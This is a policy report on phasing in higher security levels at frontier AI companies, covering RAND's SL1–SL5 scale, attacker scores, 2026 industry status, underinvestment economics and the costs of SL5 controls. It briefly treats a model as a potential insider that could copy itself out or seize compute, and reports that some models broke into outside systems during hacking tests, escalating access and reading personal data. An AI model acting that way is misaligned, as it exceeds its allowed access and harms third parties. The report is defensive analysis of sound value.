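# Phasing in Higher Security Standards at AI Companies: Routes, Incentives and Timelines

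## The security levels and what a phase-in plan must settle

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train models at or near the most capable level of the day. They most need to guard their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model. None of these companies can yet reliably keep out the best state hackers, and the protections that would do so take years to build. A phase-in plan introduces those protections in stages, so that companies start the slow work early without bearing the whole cost at once.

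Much of the vocabulary in this debate comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by RAND, a nonprofit US research organisation. The study defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest class of attacker that a system at each level could probably stop.

### What attackers can steal, alter or break

RAND concentrated on weights for two reasons. First, stealing them spares a thief the expense of developing a model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, in addition to the data and research behind them. To run the stolen model, the thief needs only computing power, which RAND put in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal. The thief can also strip out the safety training, as Thiergart (2025) points out in *Security*.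 Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry. Second, weights are practical to protect. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, so a company has some chance of noticing when they move, and most people who use a model never need to read its weights directly.

Research methods are harder to keep secret. A training technique may fit into a few lines of code or a casual conversation, so *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out a separate five-level scale for them.

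When a model is stolen, the company keeps its own copy but loses secrecy. Tampering compromises the model's integrity, because an intruder alters the training data, code or weights and the model then behaves in ways its makers did not choose. Sabotage aims to slow or wreck the work, for instance by spoiling a training run. Thiergart expects sabotage to matter more as AI takes over AI research, because a leading company that loses even a few weeks at that stage might never catch up. The motive for sabotage would remain even if China drew level with the United States and had little left to steal. Hidden sabotage is especially hard to deal with, since at first the model may only seem to perform a little worse than expected.

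Thiergart counts the model itself as a potential attacker, which older security rules did not have to consider. A capable model with access to company systems could try to copy itself outside them or take control of computing resources, so she wants companies to treat it as a possible insider threat.

RAND's scale covers only the first of these harms, and only for weights. The study does not address poisoned training data or the protection of a model's integrity and availability. Some of its controls, such as checks on software suppliers, would also help against tampering. But a company could meet RAND's definition of SL4 while its training data remained exposed, and any rule that simply requires "SL4" would have the same gap.

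### The five levels

RAND first sorted attackers into five operational capacity categories (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each security level corresponds to one category. Here, a control is a single required security measure.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Scale of the operation | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login; logs of who had access |
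| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers; hardware security keys; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy; approval by several people for sensitive access; an insider-threat programme |
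| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing, which shields weights while in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; formal verification of key hardware |

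The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 also meets every requirement of SL1 and SL2. The steps between them are uneven. The attacker's budget grows a hundredfold from SL2 to SL3 and from SL4 to SL5, but only tenfold at the other two steps. The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

RAND also makes a weaker claim for SL5 than for SL4. It says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard state operations, but only that one could plausibly claim an SL5 system would stop most top-priority ones. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve because several of the necessary products did not exist, and thought companies would probably need help from the national security community. Serving customers is particularly difficult because an air gap, the separation of a computer network from every outside network, suits weights in storage,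 but a commercial model has to answer queries from the internet. Thiergart lists as an open question whether a company could keep running models for users at SL5.

### How RAND arrived at them

The scale rests mainly on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people: 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies (eight of them in information security), six government security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. It used these interviews and the published literature to compile 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting at the weights, in nine groups that range from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-in. RAND included a vector if there was evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret.

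The experts then estimated how likely one operation from each class would be to succeed with each vector. Scores run from 1 (a chance of up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent), in steps of 20 percentage points. The estimates assume that the target is an average technology company at SL1 and also has any specific defence that the vector targets. An operation succeeds if it makes real progress towards the weights, even if it falls well short of stealing them. The scores below are a selection.

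| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software the company has not updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Drawing on a large stock of undiscovered software flaws | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching into an air-gapped network | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Copying a model by training another on its answers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
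| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

RAND largely used these scores to assign controls to levels, placing each control at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the attack it counters. Defences against bribery therefore start at SL3, and defences against planted job candidates at SL4. RAND counts eight vectors that are open to states but out of reach for the first three classes of attacker, though its printed scores give nine. A company that prepares only for criminals can overlook all of them. Strength in one area also does not make up for weakness in another, since even perfect software does not protect against a bribed engineer.

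In the air-gap row, RAND's experts gave a top-priority state operation a 60 to 80 percent chance of getting something useful across an air gap, which helps to explain why SL5 requires so many layers around it. Each score in the table is for a single operation. If an attack has a 30 percent chance each time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is about 66 percent. RAND believes the leading states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

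The lower security levels are well supported, because the experts largely agreed about weaker attackers and about what SL1 and SL2 should contain. They disagreed sharply about state attackers. Some thought the SL3 controls would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on the low tens and others calling such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND describes the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" (a system of requirements, checks and penalties that makes organisations follow a standard). Anyone who wants to turn SL4 or SL5 into a binding rule must first settle the disagreements that RAND left open.

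The scores are also from 2024, and attackers have since acquired better tools. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). That is far fewer people than the ten professionals in RAND's third class. States have the same tools. US officials suspect that hackers tied to China used an AI-powered program called Artex to enter several government systems, including sensitive CIA and FBI networks, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). Copying a model through its answers, known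 as distillation, has become common enough that Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists it among seven kinds of misuse the company disrupted.

RAND defines a security level by the attacker it stops and then illustrates it with a list of controls. This creates a problem for anyone drafting rules, because the listed controls fall behind the definition as attackers improve. A company that has every SL3 control from the 2024 list may no longer be able to stop the criminals SL3 was meant to stop.

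### Where the companies stand in late 2026

The most telling evidence comes from Anthropic, which conceded in an August 2026 risk report that it did not yet adequately protect models at or above the level of Claude Opus 4, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). It described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using new chains of undiscovered flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said that no frontier developer met that bar. A company has little reason to admit such a weakness in itself unless it is true, but its claim about competitors carries less weight.

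Anthropic has also disclosed some of its current protections. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, its February 2026 risk report describes one SL4 control, under which machines run only approved programs, and limits on how much data can leave the network. The network enforces those limits, whereas under SL4 hardware would. OpenAI may be taking similar steps but has disclosed less. Both companies are visibly putting in more effort. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports on their recruitment of former intelligence staff. On 30 November Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks to work on protections, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Six weeks is long enough to tighten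 access rules but not to rebuild a data centre.

The newest outside estimate appeared in the Financial Times on 4 December 2026. According to Faisal's account of the story, two people familiar with security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) gives a slightly different account, placing both companies below level 3.

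Earlier estimates are similar. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a summary of a 2024 talk, put most companies at SL2 to SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart thought that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some far behind. By mid-2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap* called the industry broadly SL3. None of these estimates is an audit, and the people making them probably talk to one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They still suggest that companies have climbed about one level at most in two years. Anthropic's objection is to how the reviewers worked, and does not include a claim that the company could stop an attack by a state.

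Recent incidents are consistent with an industry that is still working to complete SL3. In March 2026 a misconfigured publishing system at Anthropic revealed the existence of its Mythos Preview model early, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code. In April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview. Nobody is known to have taken weights in any of these cases. But misconfiguration and careless suppliers are ordinary weaknesses, and RAND's SL2 includes controls against both.

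### Five choices in a phase-in plan

Besides listing controls, a plan to move companies from roughly SL3 to SL4 or SL5 has to settle who is covered, what triggers each step, how long companies have to comply, who checks that they have, and who pays.

A phase-in plan must settle which companies, models and assets it covers. RAND leaves out models whose weights the developer has published, because guarding one copy is pointless when anyone can download another. Models that a company uses only internally are a harder case. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that the stricter standard begin with internal use, with protection against at least OC4 attackers, because the most capable models usually run inside the company before anyone outside sees them. Companies also keep versions without safety guardrails for testing and versions deliberately trained to misbehave for research. A rule that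 applied only to products on sale would miss all of these. The plan must also specify whether it protects only weights or also research methods and training systems.

The trigger can be a calendar date, an event such as a known theft, or a capability threshold, which is a stated level of model ability that calls for stronger protection. Companies have mostly chosen thresholds and set them out in safety frameworks, which are published policies that link model ability to safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve such policies in 2025. Thresholds tie the expense of security to the danger a model poses, but they depend on someone testing the model, so an internal variant that nobody evaluates will never set one off.

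Deadlines have to allow for construction time. RAND advises companies to complete one level before investing in the next, except that those that must climb several levels within a few years should start the slowest items of the higher levels at once. The SL5 Task Force aimed to give US companies the option of SL5 within three years of 2025, and a draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) now refers to 2028 or 2029. The British government estimates that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks double at least every four months (cited in *Closing the AI Security Gap*). At that pace, a three-year building project spans nine doublings. If the deadline starts to run only when a model crosses a threshold, the company will have replaced that model long before the protection is ready. The trigger therefore has to be based on a forecast, or the slow work has to start before any trigger. OpenAI's framework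 partly takes the first approach, because it requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI expects to reach its "Critical" level.

A phase-in plan must also settle who checks that companies meet the standard. The company itself, an auditor it hires, an industry body or a government agency could do it, and they differ in independence, skill and access. When outsiders without access publish a rating, the company can dispute how they reached it and nobody else can tell who is right, as happened with the December reviews. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them, so the absence of a known theft is little evidence that a company is secure. Testing defences against states also takes unusual skill, and from SL4 upwards RAND calls for testers who have experience of dealing with intelligence agencies.

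The last choice is whether the company, its customers or taxpayers should pay. A company that pays for SL5 when its competitors do not also risks falling behind them, which is why *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that even a safety-minded developer should not adopt SL5 unilaterally. Thiergart suggests that governments offer cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations to companies that reach a given security level, and have intelligence agencies test those companies' defences. The company would still pay for guards and hardware, but the public would bear part of the cost through power prices and looser building rules.

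## Why companies invest less in security than society would want

Frontier AI companies have good reasons to pay for security even when nobody requires it. Their models are their main asset, and Nevo accepts in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that they already have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the prospectus for the company's planned share sale. A competitor with a stolen copy of Anthropic's best model could compete for that revenue.

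Business customers add to the pressure. Developers practically need cyber insurance and similar cover to do business with large companies, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that technology companies also increasingly advertise their safety measures to stand out from competitors. The US government is a smaller customer. Nevo puts the value of the government's AI-related contracts at $4.6 billion in August 2023. That figure is old, but Anthropic alone now takes in more than three times as much in a quarter. Official distrust can spread to private buyers, however. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026). A company could lose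 business in a similar way if the government found its security inadequate.

Companies also worry about lawsuits. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. A company that makes such promises has to count some of other people's losses as its own. The prospectus also discloses a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover.

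In a later RAND report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) doubt that these incentives make government involvement unnecessary, especially where the attacker is a state. They report that the bodies behind security rules in other high-risk industries did not trust market forces either. The companies' progress so far is consistent with that doubt. Ordinary commercial motives have brought them to roughly SL3. The criminals whom that level should stop mostly harm the company itself, through extortion or lost customers for example, while a state that steals a model may do most of its harm to other people.

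### Harm that falls on outsiders

An externality is a cost that a decision imposes on people who have no part in it. Nevo's example is a foreign adversary that plants a backdoor, a hidden way to control a model, for use in a future war. The backdoor does not reduce the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little financial reason to look for it, while the army or power grid that relies on the model bears the risk. Theft creates a similar externality, because a foreign intelligence service that uses a stolen model to break into hospitals takes no customers from the company that built it.

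Outsiders have already suffered a small harm of this kind, though it came from a failure to contain models rather than from theft. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models got into other organisations' real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed an individual's personal information. The owners of those systems had no say in how carefully Anthropic isolated its tests.

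Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, devised a standard way to work out how much a company should spend on security. Let z be the spending, S(z) the chance of a breach after that spending, and L the loss if a breach happens. The company chooses z to make this total as small as possible:

z + S(z)L

The first few million dollars a company spends on security sharply reduce the chance of a breach, and later spending reduces it less. The company therefore stops when another dollar of security saves it only a dollar of expected loss.

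Suppose, for illustration, that S(z) = 0.5/(1 + 0.02z), with money in millions of dollars. A company that spends nothing then has a 50 percent chance of a breach. The total, S(z)L + z, is lowest when (1 + 0.02z)² = 0.01L, or z = 5√L − 50. If a breach would cost the company $10 billion and outsiders another $80 billion, the best level of spending depends on whether L counts only the company's losses (10,000) or everyone's (90,000).

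| | Company counts only its own loss | Everyone's losses count |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a breach (L) | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Best spending (z) | 450 | 1,450 |
| Chance of a breach | 5% | about 1.7% |
| Expected loss | 500 | 1,500 |
| Spending plus expected loss | 950 | 2,950 |

The company stops spending at 450. Another 1,000 would reduce society's expected losses by 3,000 but the company's own by only about 333, so a manager who spent it would leave shareholders about 667 worse off. A loss nine times as large justifies only a little over three times the spending. Gordon and Loeb conclude that a firm should spend only a small fraction of its expected loss. In this example, even society as a whole would accept some risk of a breach.

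The gap is wider when each dollar buys less security, as it does against a top state attacker. If each million dollars did only a hundredth as much good, so that 0.02 in the formula became 0.0002, the company would do best to spend nothing, because even the first million would save it no more than a million. Society would do best to spend $10 billion, which would cut the chance of a breach from 50 percent to about 17 percent. Gordon and Loeb's business school concludes from their work that a firm may get a better return by protecting information of medium vulnerability than by protecting its most exposed information (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2007). A company that followed this advice could sensibly fix its ordinary weaknesses and leave state attackers for later.

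### The fear of losing speed

A company might underinvest in security even if no outsider stood to lose anything. Security takes up staff time and slows research, so a company that tightens its defences alone may fall behind. Mitch and colleagues cite former employees of AI companies who described a lax approach to security and blamed the desire not to slow progress. Mills reports that Anthropic, in its prospectus, ties its success to building the best frontier models and admits that their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research. Anthropic has dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safety research fell too far behind. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said that unilateral commitments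 made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that Anthropic's new policy includes a plan to match competitors' strong safety measures.

A simple game with two equal companies shows how this fear could leave everyone worse off. Each company either secures its models or stays fast, and the numbers are profits in arbitrary units.

| | Rival secures | Rival stays fast |
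|---|---|---|
| **Company secures** | 3 each | Company 0, rival 4 |
| **Company stays fast** | Company 4, rival 0 | 2 each |

If the rival secures its models, the company earns 4 by staying fast and 3 by securing its own. If the rival stays fast, the company earns 2 by staying fast too and nothing by securing its models. The company earns more by staying fast in either case, and so does its rival, so both stay fast and earn 2 each, although each would earn 3 if both secured their models. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

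A penalty for staying insecure can change the outcome. If the rival is secure, the penalty must exceed 1 to make security the better choice, because 4 minus the penalty must be less than 3. If the rival is fast, the penalty must exceed 2, so any penalty above 2 makes security the better choice whatever the rival does. With a penalty of 1.5, each company would want to secure its models only if it expected the other to do the same, and a verifiable promise from the other company might be enough to persuade it.

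The two arguments imply different attitudes to regulation. If harm to outsiders were the whole problem, companies would have reason to resist any rule, since complying would mean spending more on security than is profitable. They would welcome a rule that bound everyone if the race were the whole problem, because each company would gain from it. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulatory input. That fits the race argument, but it is also a convenient claim for a company that would rather not slow down.

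### How well the models fit AI companies

Nobody knows the real S(z) for a frontier AI company. Gordon and Loeb derived their model from economic concepts without data, as the Colorado State University Cybersecurity Center's *Gordon-Loeb Models* points out. The Robert H. Smith School of Business says tests in several settings have at least partly confirmed it, though. The closest thing to data on state attacks on AI companies is RAND's set of expert scores, which are too coarse to determine S(z). The worked example depends on the difference between a 5 percent and a 1.7 percent risk, and both would fall in RAND's lowest band.

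The loss is just as uncertain. Mitch and colleagues note that AI, unlike nuclear energy, offers little precedent for how a private company's security lapse could seriously harm society. A legislator therefore cannot use the formula to calculate a security budget. The formula is more reliable for showing that companies will spend too little than for showing how much more they should spend. If more spending still lowers the risk and outsiders bear part of the loss, a company that counts only its own costs and losses will underspend. RAND's more pessimistic experts would dispute that more spending on SL5 lowers the risk. If they are right, much of that money would be wasted for society as well as for the company.

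The formula also treats the attacker's target as fixed, but real attackers choose their targets. A spy service that wants any frontier model will probably go to the least protected company that has one. A company that improves its security may therefore divert the attacker to a rival, which benefits the company more than it benefits society. This gives companies another private reason to invest and partly offsets the shortfall. It also means the public gains little if only one of three equally advanced companies is secure.

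Companies can also rely on one another's security spending. Lentso's (2025) thesis extended the Gordon–Loeb model to two connected firms and found that they tended to underinvest when the effects of their spending added together, because each could benefit from the other's spending. Firms that learned from experience settled into this pattern more slowly, but they still underinvested. AI companies that share suppliers could be tempted to do the same.

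The game's payoffs are also open to dispute, because a company with a reputation for good security may win contracts that its rival cannot. If that reputation were always worth more than 2, it would have the same effect as the penalty. But a reputation is worth most to a company that stands out. Suppose it adds 2.5 when the rival is insecure and nothing when both companies are secure. A company facing a fast rival then gets 2.5 by securing, which beats 2, while a company facing a secure rival still does better by staying fast. The likely result is one secure company and one fast one whose models remain easy to steal. Customers also need a way to tell which company is secure, and the dispute over the December ratings suggests that they do not have one yet.

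Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 does not fit the game well, because the company slowed down alone. Perhaps a six-week delay harms a company far less than the game assumes, or perhaps Anthropic hoped others would follow. Real companies also compete again with every new model, so one company's restraint can influence what its rival does next. That makes cooperation more plausible than in a single round, if each can see what the other has done.

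### What liability, insurance, subsidies and mandates change

| Measure | Effect on the spending decision | Effect on the two-company game |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Raises the loss L that the company counts | Takes expected damages off the payoff for staying fast |
| Insurance | Replaces an uncertain loss with a premium | Rewards security if secure companies pay lower premiums |
| Subsidy | Makes security cheaper or more effective | Raises the payoff for securing |
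| Mandate | Sets the required protection directly | Penalises staying fast or rules it out |

A company that had to pay for all $90 billion of harm in the worked example would choose on its own to spend $1.45 billion on security. In practice, victims would have to prove whose lapse caused the harm, which is hard to do when the thief hides and a theft can stay secret for years. A company also cannot pay more than it has. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion. For a catastrophe that cost $1 trillion, the right amount to spend on prevention under the formula would be $4.95 billion, but a company that could lose at most $131 billion would choose to spend about $1.76 billion.

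Insurance may not increase companies' security spending, although American officials have long hoped that it would improve security. *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (2017), which examines such hopes in a model where attackers react to companies' defences, quotes the Department of Homeland Security's expectation that insurers would base premiums on how well companies protect themselves. *Operational Agency* expects AI liability insurance to develop in this way, as cyber insurance has. But if an insurer could observe a company's security perfectly and wanted only to break even, it would charge S(z)L. The company would then face the same total cost as it would without insurance, and would still spend 450. If the insurer could not observe the company's security, it would charge the same premium whatever the company did, and a fully insured company would have no financial reason to spend anything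 on security.

Insurance therefore helps mainly by passing on liability that the law has already created and by giving insurers a reason to inspect the company. Insurers are not fully ready for that role. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes industry warnings about "silent AI", meaning AI losses that existing policies may cover without mentioning them. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

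Subsidies would have to be large. To raise the company's security spending from 450 to 1,450 by paying a fixed share of it, the government would have to cover eight-ninths of the total, or about 1,290. The company would then pay only about 160, less than it would have spent without help. If the government paid the same share only on spending above 450, the subsidy would cost taxpayers about 890. If public research instead doubled the effect of each dollar, from 0.02 to 0.04, the company would cut its spending to about 330, but the chance of a breach would still fall from 5 percent to 3.5 percent. Better tools could also reduce the research delays that security causes, whereas a subsidy could only compensate the company for them.

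A mandate works even when a company has little to lose from a breach, and it can bind all domestic competitors at once. The penalty has to account for violations that go undetected. If inspectors catch an insecure company only half the time, the fine in the game must exceed 4 for its expected cost to exceed 2. The regulator also has to judge which controls reduce the risk enough to justify their cost, with no better data than the companies have. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules could favour large companies over small ones and give an advantage to foreign developers who do not have to follow them. Those developers can stay fast, but better security at American companies would leave them less to steal.

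## What stronger security costs in money and research speed

A company that tightens its security pays once for buildings, hardware and redesigned software, and every year for guards, vetting and monitoring. It also loses time whenever a safeguard slows its researchers. Few figures have been published on any of these burdens, and the fewest on lost time, which may be the largest.

### Buildings, equipment and staff

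The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lists most of the expensive one-off items but doesn't estimate their cost. It requires secure rooms that follow the construction rules US intelligence agencies use for secret material, with shielding against leaked radio signals and interlocking double doors at every entrance. Computers that hold the most sensitive weights go into shielded racks, and each network link between sites needs two encryption devices from different suppliers. Companies must also approach chip makers while a chip is still being designed, because current AI chips lack some of the security features that the draft requires.

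Nevo puts the cost of SL5 facilities built by the government at tens of billions of dollars, one of the few published figures. This is the cost of complete facilities. Nevo does not separate out how much more a secure data centre costs than an ordinary one, which is the figure a company would need.

*Sovereign by necessity (2026)*, an analysis of whether countries can build their own frontier AI, estimates that training programmes for 2026 models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. Chips make up about half to two-thirds of development cost, so if security features made chips 10 percent more expensive, a model would cost about 5 to 7 percent more to develop.

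Running costs are mostly wages. The SL5 draft requires two people with the company's highest internal clearance to be present in a secure room at all times. Staffing one room this way takes 336 working hours a week, or more than eight full-time jobs. At an assumed $300,000 a job, that is about $2.5 million a year, which is small next to the cost of a training run. The company must also vet its staff again every 13 to 18 months, monitor them in between, and pay people to review suspicious incoming data. The draft doesn't estimate these costs either.

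The burden on daily work rises steeply with each security level. For protecting research methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect little disruption at the first two levels and noticeable constraints at the third. They expect the fourth and fifth to reshape how a company operates. RAND says that SL4 for weights requires "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency" than the levels below it. Frontier companies are at roughly SL3, so they have already taken most of the least disruptive steps.

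### How the controls slow a working day

A researcher who studies the inner workings of a frontier model may need direct access to its weights. Normally the researcher writes a few lines of code, runs them on the model, looks at the result and tries again. Under the SL5 draft, the weights sit in a "weight enclave", a small isolated network inside a larger air-gapped one. The draft bans interactive coding there and requires every program to be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs. If, for example, one attempt takes 10 minutes and testing and signing add 30, an eight-hour day has room for 12 attempts instead of 48, and a typing error can use up one of them.

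The draft limits this loss by keeping the enclaves small. In the wider air-gapped network, researchers can still prototype quickly, and code that has not passed full human review can run on confined machines with few privileges. A researcher could try an idea on a less sensitive model there and take only the promising version into the enclave. This works less well for research on the frontier model itself.

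The air gap also causes delays. The researcher cannot download a software library or look something up online from a work machine. New data waits in a staging area while automated filters check it for poisoned or malicious content, and a person reviews what the filters flag. The secure rooms allow no wireless devices, cameras, microphones or video calls, so talking to a colleague in another city may mean leaving the room. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would ban AI coding assistants that run on outside systems at their fourth level and above. An AI company can reduce this loss more than most organizations can, because it can run its own models inside the isolated network.

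Limits on copying affect some kinds of work far more than others. The SL5 draft uses hardware to cap how fast data can leave an enclave, so that stealing the weights would take impractically long. If the weights fill two terabytes and the company wants a theft at full speed to take a year, the cap is about 5.5 gigabytes a day. That is enough for more than a billion tokens of text. But a full record of a model's internal activity might take two megabytes per token (100 layers, each with 10,000 numbers of two bytes), so a researcher could export records for only about 2,700 tokens, or 2,000 words, a day.

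This may be why RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought companies could impose them without significantly limiting legitimate use, while others expected severe harm. Each side could be right about different kinds of work. The SL5 draft suggests analysing bulky data inside the enclave and sending out only the results. It also suggests removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave.

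Training a model across several data centres is a harder problem. The draft confines each enclave to one building and forbids direct network links between enclaves, so large transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media. It acknowledges that distributed training may be infeasible under this rule, and raises the possibility of carrying updates between sites once a day. For a company that trains across several sites, this restriction could be more burdensome than all the others combined.

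Two-person approval adds waiting time. A researcher who needs four approvals a day and waits 15 minutes for each loses an hour, or an eighth of the workday, unless they have other work to do while waiting. The approver loses time as well. The SL5 draft lets companies choose which actions need a second person, but emphasizes those that involve weights or encryption keys. For operations on weights, one of the two must hold the highest clearance, so requests could pile up at a company with few such people. The company could reduce the backlog by approving a type of experiment once instead of every run.

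RAND proposes restricted interfaces to the weights, which let a researcher run permitted operations on a model but not copy it. More people can then work with the model safely, and fewer need access that calls for close supervision. RAND thinks such interfaces could significantly ease the conflict between security and productivity.

Vetting mainly slows hiring. New employees fill in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's security clearance questionnaire, and for the most sensitive jobs the company also interviews them and their referees. The draft allows provisional access, with extra safeguards, while vetting is under way. Staff in sensitive positions later have to report foreign contacts, accept limits on second jobs and give notice of travel.

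The draft's escort rule could be more disruptive than the vetting. Staff may only access the air-gapped network from secure rooms, where anyone without the highest clearance needs a constant escort. Read literally, this means that each researcher on the network must either hold that clearance or be escorted by a colleague who does. A company with hundreds of researchers could hardly work that way, so a later draft will probably have to relax the rule or provide for far more people to be cleared.

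Protecting research methods also burdens people who never touch the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely on compartments, which limit each employee to the projects they need to know about. At their highest security level, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments or work remotely on protected methods, and the company may need living quarters on site. They recognise that compartmentalising is particularly hard in AI research, where people often combine ideas from several areas.

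Some of these costs could shrink as AI systems take over more of the research. AI agents can work inside an air gap, and they don't need phones, commutes or background interviews. The SL5 draft is written chiefly for a company close to automating its research. At that stage, more of a model's value comes from internal use than from customers, so cutting the model off from the internet loses less of its value. Delays would then come from human review, because agents can write code faster than people can check it, and from daily token allowances, because thousands of agents could use up even a billion tokens a day.

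A company can also prepare for an air gap before it has to work behind one. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, an online post for chief information security officers, gives the toy example of laying extra network cables that stay unused. It also suggests recording which websites employees rely on, with their consent, to learn what an air gap would disrupt. Nevo argues that developing such options does not in itself slow AI progress. It does take security engineers away from other work.

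### Anthropic's test of an isolated research environment

Anthropic has come closest to measuring the loss directly. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), a public list of dated goals, includes "moonshot" security projects, and its *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of earlier versions, shows how the plan changed. In February 2026 the company promised to start one to three of these projects by 1 April. The candidates included a mock research environment under extreme security, a pilot of continuous vetting for high-risk jobs, and a trial in which staff would use models only through an interface, without access to the raw weights. Anthropic chose the mock environment and a method of checking that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights.

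Anthropic wanted to use the mock environment to see what its main workflows and infrastructure would look like under extreme security, and how this would affect productivity. It planned to simulate isolated networks at very small scale, with "green lines" for limited remote connections and matching physical security. The first phase, due 15 May, consisted of an inventory of the necessary components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Anthropic gave itself two more weeks to decide what to do next.

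On 5 May it moved the deadline to 30 September, having decided to put the resources into a broad programme of smaller security improvements that it expected to do more for safety in the near term. It also said early discussions had left it "skeptical" that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. It still kept the first phase, hoping to reach a more confident view.

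In an update on 19 October, Anthropic said it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal. It had prototyped its main workflows and infrastructure under extreme security and examined the systems that would take longest to adapt for air-gapped work. Most of the effort went into prototype environments where it ran workloads to test how much productivity would fall. It had also listed the controls it would need and begun putting them into production.

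Anthropic did not focus on the matching physical security because it gave priority to other work. Its tests therefore probably miss much of the time that staff would lose to escorts, entry checks and banned devices. The update includes no productivity figure or estimate of costs or timelines. Anthropic redacts parts of the public roadmap to protect trade secrets and avoid helping attackers, so it may have numbers that it has shown only to its employees and board.

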